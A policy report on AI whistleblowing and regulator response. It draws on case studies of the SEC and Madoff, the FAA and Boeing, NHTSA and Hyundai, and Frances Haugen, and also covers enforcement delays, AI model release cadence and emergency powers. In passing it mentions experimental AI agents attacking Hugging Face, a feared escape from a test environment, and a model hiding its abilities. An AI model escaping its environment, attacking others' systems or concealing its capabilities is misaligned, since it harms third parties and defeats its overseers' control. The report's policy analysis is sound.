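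Evidence on staff at AI companies is much thinner. AIWI interviewed current and former employees of frontier developers for its 2025 appeal *Call on AI Companies* and found that many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One said, "I'm not well-informed about our company's whistleblowing procedures". AIWI was campaigning for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and people who agree to talk to such a group may be unusually worried. The interviews make it plausible that distrust is common but cannot show what share of employees feel it. They also took place before SB 53 required large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting process.

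AIWI has since developed a survey of AI insiders with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. AIWI says it uses the answers for its own strategy and for research on the field, and does not rank companies. It also told Transformer, for the article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, that one AI company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign aimed at the company's employees.

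### Applying the findings to AI

The finding that employees see what others miss is the one that applies most easily to AI. Short sellers and journalists can study a company's published accounts for signs of fraud, but they have no comparable record of a model that only its developer has used. The evidence about industry regulators applies less well. They revealed 13 per cent of the frauds, sometimes while using their legal powers to look into something else, but no American regulator has similar routine access to frontier models.

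The results on penalties are much less relevant. The SEC enforces detailed rules, can demand documents and can usually estimate how much investors lost. SB 53 caps fines, so even excellent evidence from an insider could not raise penalties by as much as Call and colleagues found unless the state proved many violations. An employee's evidence also cannot raise penalties when the danger she reports breaks no law.

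Wilde's result depends on what managers fear. OSHA has to pass allegations of financial misconduct to the SEC, so the managers in his study had good reason to expect scrutiny from an agency that could punish them. If an AI developer's employee reports a danger that breaks no law to California's Attorney General, the developer's lawyers may advise that the Attorney General can do little about it. The developer might still make changes to avoid bad publicity or a lawsuit, but the effect would probably be weaker than in finance.

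Workplace safety is a closer match, because people who complain to OSHA are often worried about an accident that has not happened yet. OSHA can also act on some hazards that no specific rule covers, because federal law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The fines in the press release study were tiny, so their size is unlikely to explain any improvement in safety, but OSHA could send an inspector who knew what to look for. Among the offices that take reports about AI, only the EU's AI Office has a comparable power.

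If AI employees respond as workers near a punished employer did, publicity about California's lawsuit against OpenAI should bring the state more reports for a few months, including from employees of other developers. The effect would probably be stronger if Bonta could say that an insider's report started the case, but that might expose the insider.

Researchers will struggle to find out whether any of this happens. OSHA oversees so many workplaces that researchers could compare hundreds of counties and count injuries month by month. But SB 53 applies to only a few companies, and the catastrophes it is meant to prevent are too rare for that kind of comparison.

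## Four cases of warnings given to regulators

In a few famous cases, official inquiries and enforcement records can show what officials did with a particular tip, or where the handling of a good report went wrong. Data on thousands of tips lack this detail. The four cases below come from finance, aviation, car safety and social media. They illustrate how reports fail or succeed but not how often, because hardly anyone studies an agency's handling of a single report so closely unless the outcome was extraordinary.

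### Madoff and the Securities and Exchange Commission

In December 2008 Bernard Madoff, a prominent Wall Street trader, confessed that his investment business was a Ponzi scheme, in which a swindler pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Harry Markopolos, an investment analyst in Boston, had been warning the SEC about him since May 2000. Markopolos had never worked for Madoff. He and three colleagues relied on marketing documents, financial statements and conversations with staff at funds that had invested with Madoff.

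Markopolos told Congress that he had written to the SEC in 2000, 2001, 2005, 2007 and 2008 (House Committee on Financial Services, *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures*, 2009). He put the size of the fraud at $3 billion to $7 billion when he first wrote, $12 billion to $20 billion in October 2001, $30 billion in November 2005 and $50 billion at the end. Those totals include profits that Madoff invented, and the investors who lost money had paid in roughly $20 billion more than they withdrew. Still, stopping Madoff in 2000 would have spared everyone who invested afterwards.

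The argument against Madoff could be made without secret documents. He claimed to protect his investments by trading stock options, contracts that fix a price for a later purchase or sale. The options exchanges did not have enough volume for the trades he reported, and to trade elsewhere he would have needed other traders willing to lose money to him year after year. Hedgeweek's *SEC did not properly investigate Madoff’s trading, says inspector general* recounts that employees of another investment firm had worked this out in emails that an SEC examiner found in April 2004.

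After the confession, the SEC's Inspector General, David Kotz, had his staff search about 3.7 million emails and interview 122 people. Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, counted six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008. The SEC had carried out two investigations and three examinations of Madoff's investment business, but had never confirmed with an independent third party that he was trading at all. It came close several times:

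- In 1992 examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which keeps track of who holds which shares, but they got them from Madoff instead of the company.
- In an examination that began in 2004, staff drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), an industry regulator, for trading data. They never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review.
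- In a parallel examination, a financial institution that Madoff had named replied that his account showed no activity for the period in question. An assistant director did not follow this up, and the examiners under him testified that they never saw the reply.
- In the investigation that followed Markopolos's 2005 complaint, the NASD reported that Madoff had held no options on a particular date. The staff took no further steps.

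The two parallel examinations took place in different offices, and neither team knew about the other until Madoff mentioned it.

Markopolos's reports reached the right agency, but indirectly. In *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York*, an email to an SEC official, Markopolos (2009) wrote that he had submitted his report to the SEC's Boston office three times and that the office had sent it to New York each time. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*, the agency dismissed the first two versions and opened an investigation only after the third.

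The SEC gave that investigation to a lawyer who had joined the agency 19 months earlier, soon after law school, and had never led an investigation, according to Benefits Canada. Kotz found that the staff were sceptical of the complaint almost immediately and turned down Markopolos's offers of more evidence. They spent most of their effort on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether his investors' funds had made adequate disclosures.

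Supervisors also discouraged staff from looking beyond front-running, in which a firm trades for its own profit using advance knowledge of its clients' orders. They told staff, "Keep your eyes on the prize," according to ABC News' *SEC mishandled Madoff probes, agency watchdog says*. An internal SEC email suggests that the informant himself had offered front-running as an alternative explanation. A whistleblower who is honest about other possibilities may therefore give an inexperienced official a reason to pursue the more familiar explanation.

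In May 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the Depository Trust Company and expected them to call the company the following Monday. "I thought it was the end game, over," he later told Kotz's office, as quoted in The Royal Gazette's *Madoff was 'astonished' to escape detection by SEC*. They never called, and the fraud continued for another two and a half years.

Kotz found no evidence that bribery, personal relationships or pressure from senior officials had influenced the SEC's work. Lack of authority was not the problem either, since private firms with no power to demand documents had looked at the same warning signs and declined to invest. Senator Richard Shelby, a Republican, argued in *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, 2010) that the agency did not know how to use the resources it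 already had. Shelby was resisting the SEC's requests for more money, but Kotz's account largely supports him, since a letter to the NASD would have cost almost nothing.

The inquiries also did some harm. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and some were reassured that it had found no fraud. An AI developer could use an inconclusive inquiry in the same way to reassure customers or other regulators.

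Kotz considered recommending that the SEC have someone experienced in the subject review a tip before dropping it, and record who dropped it and why. The SEC's new chair, Mary Schapiro, asked Congress for the power to pay whistleblowers, and Congress granted it in 2010.

### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor led flight software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the model in March 2017.

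Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records and heard from numerous whistleblowers for *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The staff blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Many of the employees' concerns never left the company. According to AirInsight's summary (2020), the committee found that Boeing had dismissed or inadequately addressed its staff's concerns about MCAS.

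The FAA's use of delegation made this more likely. The agency has too few engineers to do every certification check, so American law allows it to authorise a manufacturer's employees to do some on its behalf. These employees owe a duty to the FAA, but Boeing pays and promotes them. In a 2016 Boeing survey of them, 39 per cent of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

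In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. House investigators found no evidence that the company had told the FAA about the test. If an employee had reported it, FAA engineers would have had good reason to question the whole design.

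Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory near Seattle, did raise an alarm, though about a different problem. In June 2018 he urged the head of the 737 programme to halt production because tired and hurried workers were making mistakes. Boeing kept the line running. Pierson retired that summer, wrote to Boeing's chief executive after the first crash, and took his concerns to federal agencies after the second. His law firm, Constantine Cannon, regards the House report as confirming his concerns about production quality and weak oversight. But the investigators attributed the crashes mainly to the design of MCAS, so even a prompt inspection of the factory might not have prevented them.

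Some warnings came from the FAA's own staff. Its managers overruled specialists who thought Boeing had not adequately protected the MAX's rudder cables from fragments of a broken engine. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes could happen over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software, and the second crash came 132 days after the first.

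Democratic staff wrote the House report, but a Senate committee with a Republican chairman reached similar conclusions about the FAA in December 2020. The committee had heard from more than 50 whistleblowers, many of them from the agency, and found that the FAA retaliated against employees who reported safety problems. An outside engineer who asked the FAA for an independent judgement would have been relying on managers who did not always listen to their own experts.

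Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the agency's rules. If so, an employee who understood the risk from MCAS might have had a danger to report but no violation. Even so, the FAA, unlike California's officials, could have refused to certify an aircraft it considered unsafe, but the people best placed to warn it worked for Boeing.

Later in 2020 Congress extended whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers and required the FAA to approve the individuals who perform checks on its behalf. Evaluators embedded at AI developers could come under similar pressure if governments relied on them instead of hiring their own experts.

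### Hyundai, Kia and the car-safety regulator

In 2016 Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea, flew to Washington with an internal report from the company's quality-control team. He told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, that Hyundai was not doing enough about an engine defect that increased the risk of crashes (Posky, 2021, *NHTSA Gives Hyundai Safety Whistleblower $24 Million*). The defect was in the Theta II engine, which Kia also used. According to Kim's lawyers at Constantine Cannon, the defect could make vehicles stall at high speed and catch fire.

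Hyundai fired Kim later that year and accused him of leaking trade secrets. American law forbids carmakers to retaliate against employees who report defects, but it is doubtful that the law would have protected an engineer in Seoul.

Kim's report suited the regulator's powers unusually well. A carmaker that knows of a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and recall the vehicles, even if they meet every technical standard. Kim could show what the company had known and when, so investigators could compare those dates with the recalls. His report therefore contained evidence of a violation as well as a danger. SB 53 imposes no comparable duty to report dangers.

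NHTSA opened formal inquiries into Hyundai and Kia in 2017 and settled them in November 2020. It concluded that the companies had been late in recalling more than 1.6 million vehicles and had given it inaccurate information about serious defects. The agency put the combined penalties at $210 million. The companies paid $81 million in cash, had to spend $56 million on safety improvements, and would owe the other $73 million only if they failed to meet the terms of the settlement. NBC Philadelphia's *US Regulators Award Hyundai-Kia Whistleblower $24M in Engine Recall Case* gives a total of $137 million because it leaves out the $73 million.

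In November 2021 NHTSA gave Kim $24.3 million, 30 per cent of the cash, the highest share the law allows. He had waited about five years. Congress had created the reward programme in 2015, but NHTSA was still drafting its rules when it announced the award. According to Mayer Brown (2024), the agency began the rulemaking in April 2023 and finished it only in December 2024. It could pay Kim before then because the programme had taken effect without the rules.

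This is the clearest enforcement effect in the four cases. NHTSA could pay Kim only if his information had contributed significantly to a successful action, and the agency said it had. The effect on road safety is less certain. Hyundai first recalled some of the cars in 2015, before Kim went to Washington. In March 2017, several months after his visit, Hyundai and Kia recalled about 1.2 million more. His evidence may have hastened that recall, but the companies were also receiving complaints from drivers whose engines had failed.

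A lawyer at NHTSA now reads each whistleblower's report and sends it to the appropriate investigators, according to NHTSA's *Whistleblower Program*. The agency does not give whistleblowers progress updates beyond what it publishes about investigations and recalls.

### Frances Haugen's documents

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, left the company in May 2021 with thousands of pages of internal documents. They included research on how Instagram, which Facebook owns, affected teenage girls. She gave the documents to the SEC, Congress and the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing articles about them in September. She testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October.

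Fortune (2021) reported that some of the documents also went to the attorneys general of California, Vermont, Tennessee, Massachusetts and Nebraska, and that Haugen had spoken to lawmakers in France and Britain and a member of the European Parliament. Two groups of news organisations received redacted versions, without the names of users and junior employees.

Haugen initially filed eight complaints with the SEC, according to Just Security. Because the SEC protects investors, her lawyers had to present harm to teenagers as a financial matter. In one complaint, she accused Facebook of misleading statements about its effects on teenagers and argued that this mattered to investors because consumers might turn against the product (Fox Business, *Facebook Whistleblower’s Claims Test SEC’s Reach*). To bring a case, the SEC would have to prove that Facebook knew its statements were false or misleading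 and that they were important to investors' decisions. Axios' *New complaints unlikely to hobble Facebook* (2021) doubted that the evidence was strong enough.

*Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Files More Complaints with SEC* (Popovich, 2022) reported in February 2022 that Haugen's lawyers had filed two more complaints. According to the Social Science Research Council, these concerned misinformation about the climate and covid-19. By the end of 2025 the SEC had announced no case against the company over any of the ten complaints, and no other public action can be traced to them, though the SEC may have investigated privately.

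The press had a much faster effect. On 27 September 2021, 13 days after the Journal's article on teenage girls, Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. It had resisted months of pressure over the plan, including a request in May from 44 attorneys general to stop, so the publicity was probably why Facebook paused the plan when it did.

On 18 November 2021 a coalition of state attorneys general announced an investigation into Instagram's effects on young people, citing the reports about the company's own research. Eight states led the coalition, including all five on Fortune's list. In October 2023 more than 40 states sued Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company. Unlike the SEC, the states could use consumer protection law, which covers misleading statements to parents and users as well as to investors. Haugen's documents were clearly important to the investigation,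 though the states had already been worried about Instagram and later obtained more evidence themselves.

Congress gave Haugen the most prominent hearing but did less with her evidence. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, who had led the hearing, introduced a bill on children's online safety in February 2022. The Senate passed it in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. European lawmakers passed a law regulating large platforms in 2022, but the European Commission had proposed it in 2020, before Haugen went public.

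### Expertise, authority, independence and speed

| | SEC on Madoff | FAA on Boeing | NHTSA on Hyundai and Kia | Recipients of Haugen's documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Inexperienced staff misunderstood the complaint | Relied heavily on Boeing's engineers | Specialists in vehicle defects | The states knew consumer law; the SEC knew securities law |
| Authority | Sufficient | Sufficient | Sufficient | Good for the states, doubtful for the SEC |
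| Independence | No improper influence found | Weak | No problem reported | No problem reported |
| Speed | No effective action in over eight years | Aircraft kept flying between the crashes | About four years to the penalties | Two months to a state investigation, two years to the lawsuits |

The SEC and the FAA had more power over Madoff and Boeing than any American agency has over an AI developer, and both still failed. New emergency powers for AI would not alone prevent an official from misunderstanding a report or believing the company's answer. But NHTSA's case shows that an expert's work is much easier when the law requires a company to disclose dangers. Kim's documents would have been far less useful to an official who could act only after a crash.

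The SEC's investigation of Madoff failed even though its staff were independent of him, because they accepted his explanations. At the FAA, the lack of independence was closely connected to the lack of expertise. An agency that cannot judge a design itself has to ask someone who can, and the people who know the design best usually work for the manufacturer. Relying on a company's own experts would be a serious danger for a small AI office in California or New York.

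Officials could have exposed Madoff by asking an outside body whether his trades had taken place, but no one outside an AI developer keeps comparable records of what happens in its test environment. An official who doubts an employee's warning may therefore have to rely on the company's logs or seek a new experiment on the model, and most of the agencies cannot demand such an experiment.

The quickest response in any of the cases followed a newspaper article, as did OpenAI's withdrawal of its exit agreements in 2024. Yet the AI whistleblower protections in SB 53 and the federal bill do not cover employees who go to the press. Publicity also works best when the public can easily understand the harm. A newspaper could explain research on unhappy teenagers in a paragraph, but a flaw in a test environment would be harder to make vivid before anything had escaped.

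Even NHTSA's success would be slow by the standards of AI. Late penalties still helped drivers because many of the defective cars were still on the road, but four years after a warning about an AI model, its developer would probably have replaced it several times.

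## Whether a regulator can act in time

NHTSA's case against Hyundai and Kia took four years, which was not exceptionally slow. The SEC typically needs about two years to bring a case after opening an investigation, while leading AI developers release a new flagship model every few months. Some American agencies can stop a dangerous activity within days, but they have emergency powers and technical staff that those who receive AI warnings mostly lack.

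### How long official cases take

The SEC does not publish the average time between a whistleblower's tip and the agency's action, which would be the most useful figure. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips but does not show how long any of them took. The nearest measure is the average time from the opening of an investigation to the first enforcement action. The SEC's Inspector General found that this was 24.1 months in the 2016 fiscal year and 22.8 months in 2021. In between, it rose to 25 months, against a target of 20, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Failing in RIA Enforcement Duties* (2019).

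A whistleblower usually waits longer than this average, because her tip may sit for months before anyone opens an investigation. The first action may also be only the start of a lawsuit. Debevoise (2026) notes that in the 2025 fiscal year the SEC won a final judgment over a Ponzi scheme run by the financier Robert Allen Stanford, in a case it had filed more than 15 years earlier. The average also leaves out investigations that end without a case. Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026) reports that the agency closed 1,095 matters that year without bringing a case, and filed 303 new stand-alone cases.

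Retaliation complaints are usually quicker, though still slow. OSHA, part of the Department of Labor, investigates them under 25 federal statutes. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would send complaints to the same department. An investigator collects the employer's account and the employee's reply, interviews witnesses, reads the documents and writes a conclusion, as Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections* explains.

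In its budget request for 2027, OSHA states that the average open complaint was 151 days old in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 187 the year before. That figure measures how long unfinished cases have been open so far. If complaints arrived steadily and all took equally long, the average open case would be half done, and a whole investigation would take about 300 days. If some cases take far longer than others, the average investigation is shorter than that. EHS Today reported that OSHA took 279 days on average to close an investigation in early 2020.

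The statutes give OSHA 30, 60 or 90 days to investigate, depending on the type of complaint. An audit by the Department of Labor OIG (2021), the department's internal watchdog, covered the OSHA region that includes California. FEDweek reports that investigators missed the legal deadline in 66 of 75 sampled cases, by an average of 634 days. The region's caseloads were about twice the national average, so its delays were probably among the worst in the country. OSHA has since reduced its backlog, but its whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025. It now wants to transfer responsibility for 24 of the 25 statutes, along with 38 of those staff, to a new Office of Civil Rights. That office would presumably also handle any new AI statute, and nobody yet knows how fast the office will work.

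Even a quick decision on retaliation would only give the employee her job back, not stop the test she had warned about. The delay still matters to safety because a large backlog could deter workers from reporting hazards at all, as OSHA acknowledges in its budget request.

OSHA is much faster when the complaint is about the hazard itself. It handled 30,887 such complaints in the 2025 fiscal year, and in 99 per cent of cases it either began an inquiry within one working day or sent an inspector within five. The 99 per cent figure measures only how soon OSHA starts, but an inspector who arrives within a week can see an unguarded machine and tell the employer to fix it. OSHA can respond this quickly because it already employs hundreds of inspectors who know the common hazards, whereas no American agency has a comparable staff for AI.

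### How quickly the models change

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 tests into an index of how capable AI models are. It found that 17 models took the lead after GPT-4, up to June 2026, and held it for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change about 14 times during a 22.8-month investigation. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a new lead, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

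For a warning about one company, the more useful figure is how often that company replaces its models. The table uses release dates from Epoch AI's data and omits smaller and specialised models.

| Model | Release | Days since the developer's previous model in the series |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 13 November 2025 | 98 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
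| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 28 May 2026 | 42 |

The median interval in the table is 70 days. California sued OpenAI 118 days after the company announced the attack on Hugging Face, which is quick for a lawsuit of that size but longer than any of the intervals. The EU's AI Office gives itself three months just to tell a whistleblower what it has done about her report.

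These comparisons make regulators look slightly worse than they are, because a new model does not necessarily make an old warning obsolete. If a company's test environment has a flaw, the next three models may all run in that environment, and an order to fix the flaw would still be useful a year later. A report that one model hides its abilities loses its value much sooner.

In another way the comparisons are too generous, because a model can do harm before its release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were experimental. Companies also put unreleased models to practical use. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, selected partners had already been using it to find and fix bugs. This use was defensive, but it shows that an agency that waits for a model's release may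 act too late. Ziosi and colleagues want California to prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. Most of that research would happen inside the companies, possibly long before they released anything.

The engineer expects a break-out during the test, so a regulator would have to act before the test starts. She wrote a week before then. An agency that took ten weeks to respond, the median interval between releases, would be nine weeks late.

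### A simple model of the chances

Four of the seven steps from a warning to an action remain once the report has reached an agency. The chance of an effect in time is the product of their probabilities, each one conditional on success at the steps before it:

P(effect in time) = P(understood) × P(fitting power) × P(power used) × P(finished in time)

All the values below are invented. They illustrate how the steps combine and are not estimates for any real agency.

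| | Understood | Fitting power | Power used | In time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Certain authority | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Much faster procedure | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Both | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Both, but officials rarely dare to use the power | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.07 |

With the starting values, about one sound warning in seventeen has an effect in time. Making sure the agency has authority to act doubles that chance, and a fast procedure triples it. Speed matters more only because its starting value is the lowest. If the agency finished in time nine times out of ten, more speed would add little, and the largest remaining problems would be the agency's lack of authority and reluctance to use it.

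In the last row, Congress has given the agency a strong emergency power, but the agency uses it in only one suitable case in ten, so the result is hardly better than at the start. This worry is realistic because officials may hesitate to halt a company's most valuable project on one employee's word, especially if a mistake could end in court.

The model leaves out everything that happens before the warning reaches an agency. It allows for only one attempt, although a whistleblower can approach several agencies, and it does not count cases where a company fixes the problem without an order. It assigns no value to late action. It also leaves out false alarms. An agency that believed more reports and acted on them faster would stop more dangerous tests, but also more harmless ones.

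### Emergency powers in other fields

A court can act within hours by issuing a temporary restraining order. In an American federal court, a judge may issue one without hearing the other side if sworn facts clearly show that immediate and irreparable injury will occur before the other side can respond. The order normally lasts no more than 14 days. California's state courts apply a similar test of "great or irreparable injury" and hold a hearing within about three weeks. The judge then decides whether to grant a preliminary injunction, which can last until the trial.

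The Stanford case shows how quickly a court can act once an agency asks. When the SEC sued in February 2009, a judge halted the scheme and froze the defendants' assets in about a day. But the SEC's Inspector General found in 2010 that staff in its Fort Worth office had suspected a Ponzi scheme since 1997, nearly 12 years before the agency went to court.

Suppose California's Attorney General asked for such an order based on the engineer's evidence. The engineer could describe the hole in the test environment in a sworn statement and attach the logs that show it. The date of the test would show that the danger is immediate, and a judge might well accept that the injury would be irreparable, because a model's copying of a hospital's records could not be undone. The state would find it harder to show that the injury *will* happen, because the engineer knows only that it might. The attack on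 Hugging Face helps, because the state can now point to a similar failure that did happen.

The state would also have to name a law that the company was breaking or about to break. If the company had made no false statement and broken no promise, the state would have to rely on public nuisance. Since the state Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, California courts have presumed that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant when a public body will probably win a case under a law that expressly allows injunctions.

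Even with that help, a contested injunction takes time. California sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft in May 2020 over the status of their drivers, and a judge granted a preliminary injunction 97 days later. An appeals court suspended it while the companies appealed, and in November voters approved a measure that exempted them. A sworn statement can also reveal the engineer's identity, even if the court seals her name.

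The FAA can order corrections to an aircraft without going to a judge. It does this by issuing a binding order called an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. It normally lets the public comment first, but it can skip this step in an emergency, and the directive then binds airlines as soon as they receive it. Nine days after the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA used an emergency directive to tell crews how to respond to false sensor readings. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, and the next day the FAA grounded similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them.

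A directive requires neither a violation nor an accident, so the FAA can issue one in response to an insider's warning. An engineer with a simulator result like the one Boeing kept to itself could in principle have supplied all the evidence the FAA needed. But the FAA issued both emergency directives after accidents had made the defect hard to dispute. After the first crash it chose the milder remedy, and the aircraft kept flying until the second crash.

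The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a plant to stop before the operator has had a hearing if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that the operator broke a rule wilfully. The operator can immediately ask for a review by arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" instead of adequate evidence. In March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about a week after it received information that staff were sleeping in the control room, which an outsider could hardly have seen. The plant stayed shut for two years.

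An unsupported report from an insider would probably fail the NRC's test, since it might be the kind of unfounded allegation the rule excludes. It could pass once officials had checked it. The NRC can often check a claim within hours because it stations inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. An official in Sacramento who received the engineer's letter would have nobody inside the company to send to the test environment.

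The FAA and the NRC regulate activities that need their permission. When they order an aircraft grounded or a nuclear plant shut down, they suspend an approval they had granted, and they can compare what they find with detailed standards for a safe design. AI developers don't need an American agency's approval to train or test a model. The proposed FRONTIER Act would allow a comparable order for AI, but only against an imminent catastrophic risk.

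### What late action can still do

For some harms, late action is close to useless. If thieves copy a model's weights, a fine two years later will not retrieve the copies, and an agent that has escaped onto other companies' computers may be equally hard to recall. But many problems that insiders report continue for a long time, as most did in Beri and Baker's sample. The SEC's report for 2025 describes a tipster who received about $2 million after alerting staff to a possible continuing fraud. The tip led the agency to open an investigation and helped stop the fraud, although some investors had presumably lost money by then.

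Late punishment can also influence the next decision, at the same company or at another. How much it deters depends on its size as well as its timing. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the highest fine for a single violation of SB 53 is less than one day's revenue. The EU's maximum fine, 3 per cent of turnover, equals about 11 days' revenue. Managers who expect a lead over their competitors to last seven weeks may accept either fine to avoid a month's delay, particularly if they might not have to pay it for years. An order to change how the company tests its models would probably worry them more.

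A report that comes too late to prevent harm may still preserve evidence. The SEC says prompt reports let it gather evidence before the evidence becomes harder to reach, and sue before the legal deadline. In 2025 it reduced eight awards because the whistleblowers had delayed unreasonably. For AI, the evidence may include logs of what thousands of agents did during a test, which a company might routinely delete to save storage. An official who has no power to stop the test can at least tell the company to keep the logs. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve the relevant records, and destroying them to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. California has four years to sue under its Unfair Competition Law.

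Lawmakers can also use old cases when they write new laws. Congress created the SEC's reward programme after Madoff's fraud and strengthened oversight of aircraft makers after the 737 MAX crashes. Reports made under SB 53 could inform a federal law before a disaster, if California shares enough of them.

A company may also change its conduct because it expects scrutiny, which is how Wilde explains the better accounting he found after employees' allegations. This can happen even if the agency is slow, as long as the company knows or suspects that someone is looking. A slow investigation can even add to the pressure, since lenders, investors and business partners ask about it while it is open. The pressure is weaker if managers believe the agency will eventually close the file, as the SEC did 1,095 times in 2025. It can also make a company's conduct worse, because managers who know that an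 order is months away might hurry to finish a risky test before it arrives, or stop writing down their doubts.

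## Proposals to make government act on reports

Harry Markopolos needed someone at the SEC to understand his reports on Madoff and decide what to do about them. He didn't need protection from retaliation, because he had never worked for Madoff. Most proposals on AI whistleblowing still focus on restricting employers, but several would put duties on agencies or give them new powers.

### A duty to answer and record a decision

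Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, recommend that agencies have fixed deadlines for acknowledging every report and for telling the whistleblower what they have done, such as the seven days and three months in the EU Whistleblower Directive. They also want agencies to publish anonymised figures on the reports they receive, the outcomes and how long each case took. They argue that without deadlines insiders expect nobody to act, and that this expectation is the primary deterrent to whistleblowing, a stronger claim than the surveys support.

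An official could meet such deadlines by writing that the matter is under review. American law requires more when a federal employee tells the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency, about wrongdoing or a substantial and specific danger. The office has 45 days to decide whether the disclosure is substantially likely to show what the employee claims. If it is, the head of the agency concerned must investigate and report in writing, normally within 60 days. The employee may comment on the findings, which the Special Counsel sends to the President and Congress. If the Special Counsel does not take up the matter, the office must tell the employee why and name other offices to try.

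California could require its Attorney General to record within ten days whether he will investigate, refer or close an employee's report, and why. An official explaining the decision to close the engineer's report would at least have to notice that the test she feared was a week away. The Legislature could later find out which warnings the state had received and who had decided not to act on them.

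A duty to answer reports in writing might produce only paperwork. NHTSA must grant or deny a petition about a vehicle defect within 120 days and publish its reasons for a refusal, yet it took about two years to reject a 2019 petition about Tesla's batteries. A whistleblower also usually can't make an agency enforce the law, because the US Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce it. But an office that received only a few dozen AI reports a year could explain its decisions with little work, though the SEC could hardly do so for 27,000 tipsters a year.

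### Experts who read reports for several agencies

A shared technical unit would help officials who receive a report they cannot understand. Ganz and Koch want every agency that takes AI reports to have technical experts or ready access to them, and the Institute for Law & AI makes a similar recommendation for California. *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, by Ganz and Koch, reports that everyone who answered an AIWI survey of frontier lab employees had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The article does not say how many people answered. It also reports that California's Attorney General had announced plans to hire an AI expert. That would help, but one person cannot know every kind of model test.

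Aviation has had a unit of this kind since 1976. NASA, which has no authority over airlines, runs a confidential reporting system for the FAA. Experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics read the reports, remove details that identify the sender, and alert the FAA to urgent hazards. An AI unit could do the same for state attorneys general, OES, the FTC and the SEC. It would advise on how serious a danger was and what evidence would settle the question, and leave the legal decision to the agency.

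CAISI seems a good place for such a unit because it already tests frontier models, but developers give it access voluntarily and might give less if its staff also read complaints about them. A separate office would avoid that problem, though many of its experts would still have ties to developers. Reviewers could declare these ties and not review reports about former employers. Some conflicts of interest would remain, but fewer than if the agency relied on the company's own staff.

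AIWI's Third Opinion service already gives insiders a private version of this help. They can anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The answers may help an employee write a clearer report, but officials still need someone who can understand it.

### A power to act on a danger

Ganz and Koch think having an agency with the power to act on reports matters as much as protecting whistleblowers, but they don't say how that power should work. Legislators could create that power in two ways.

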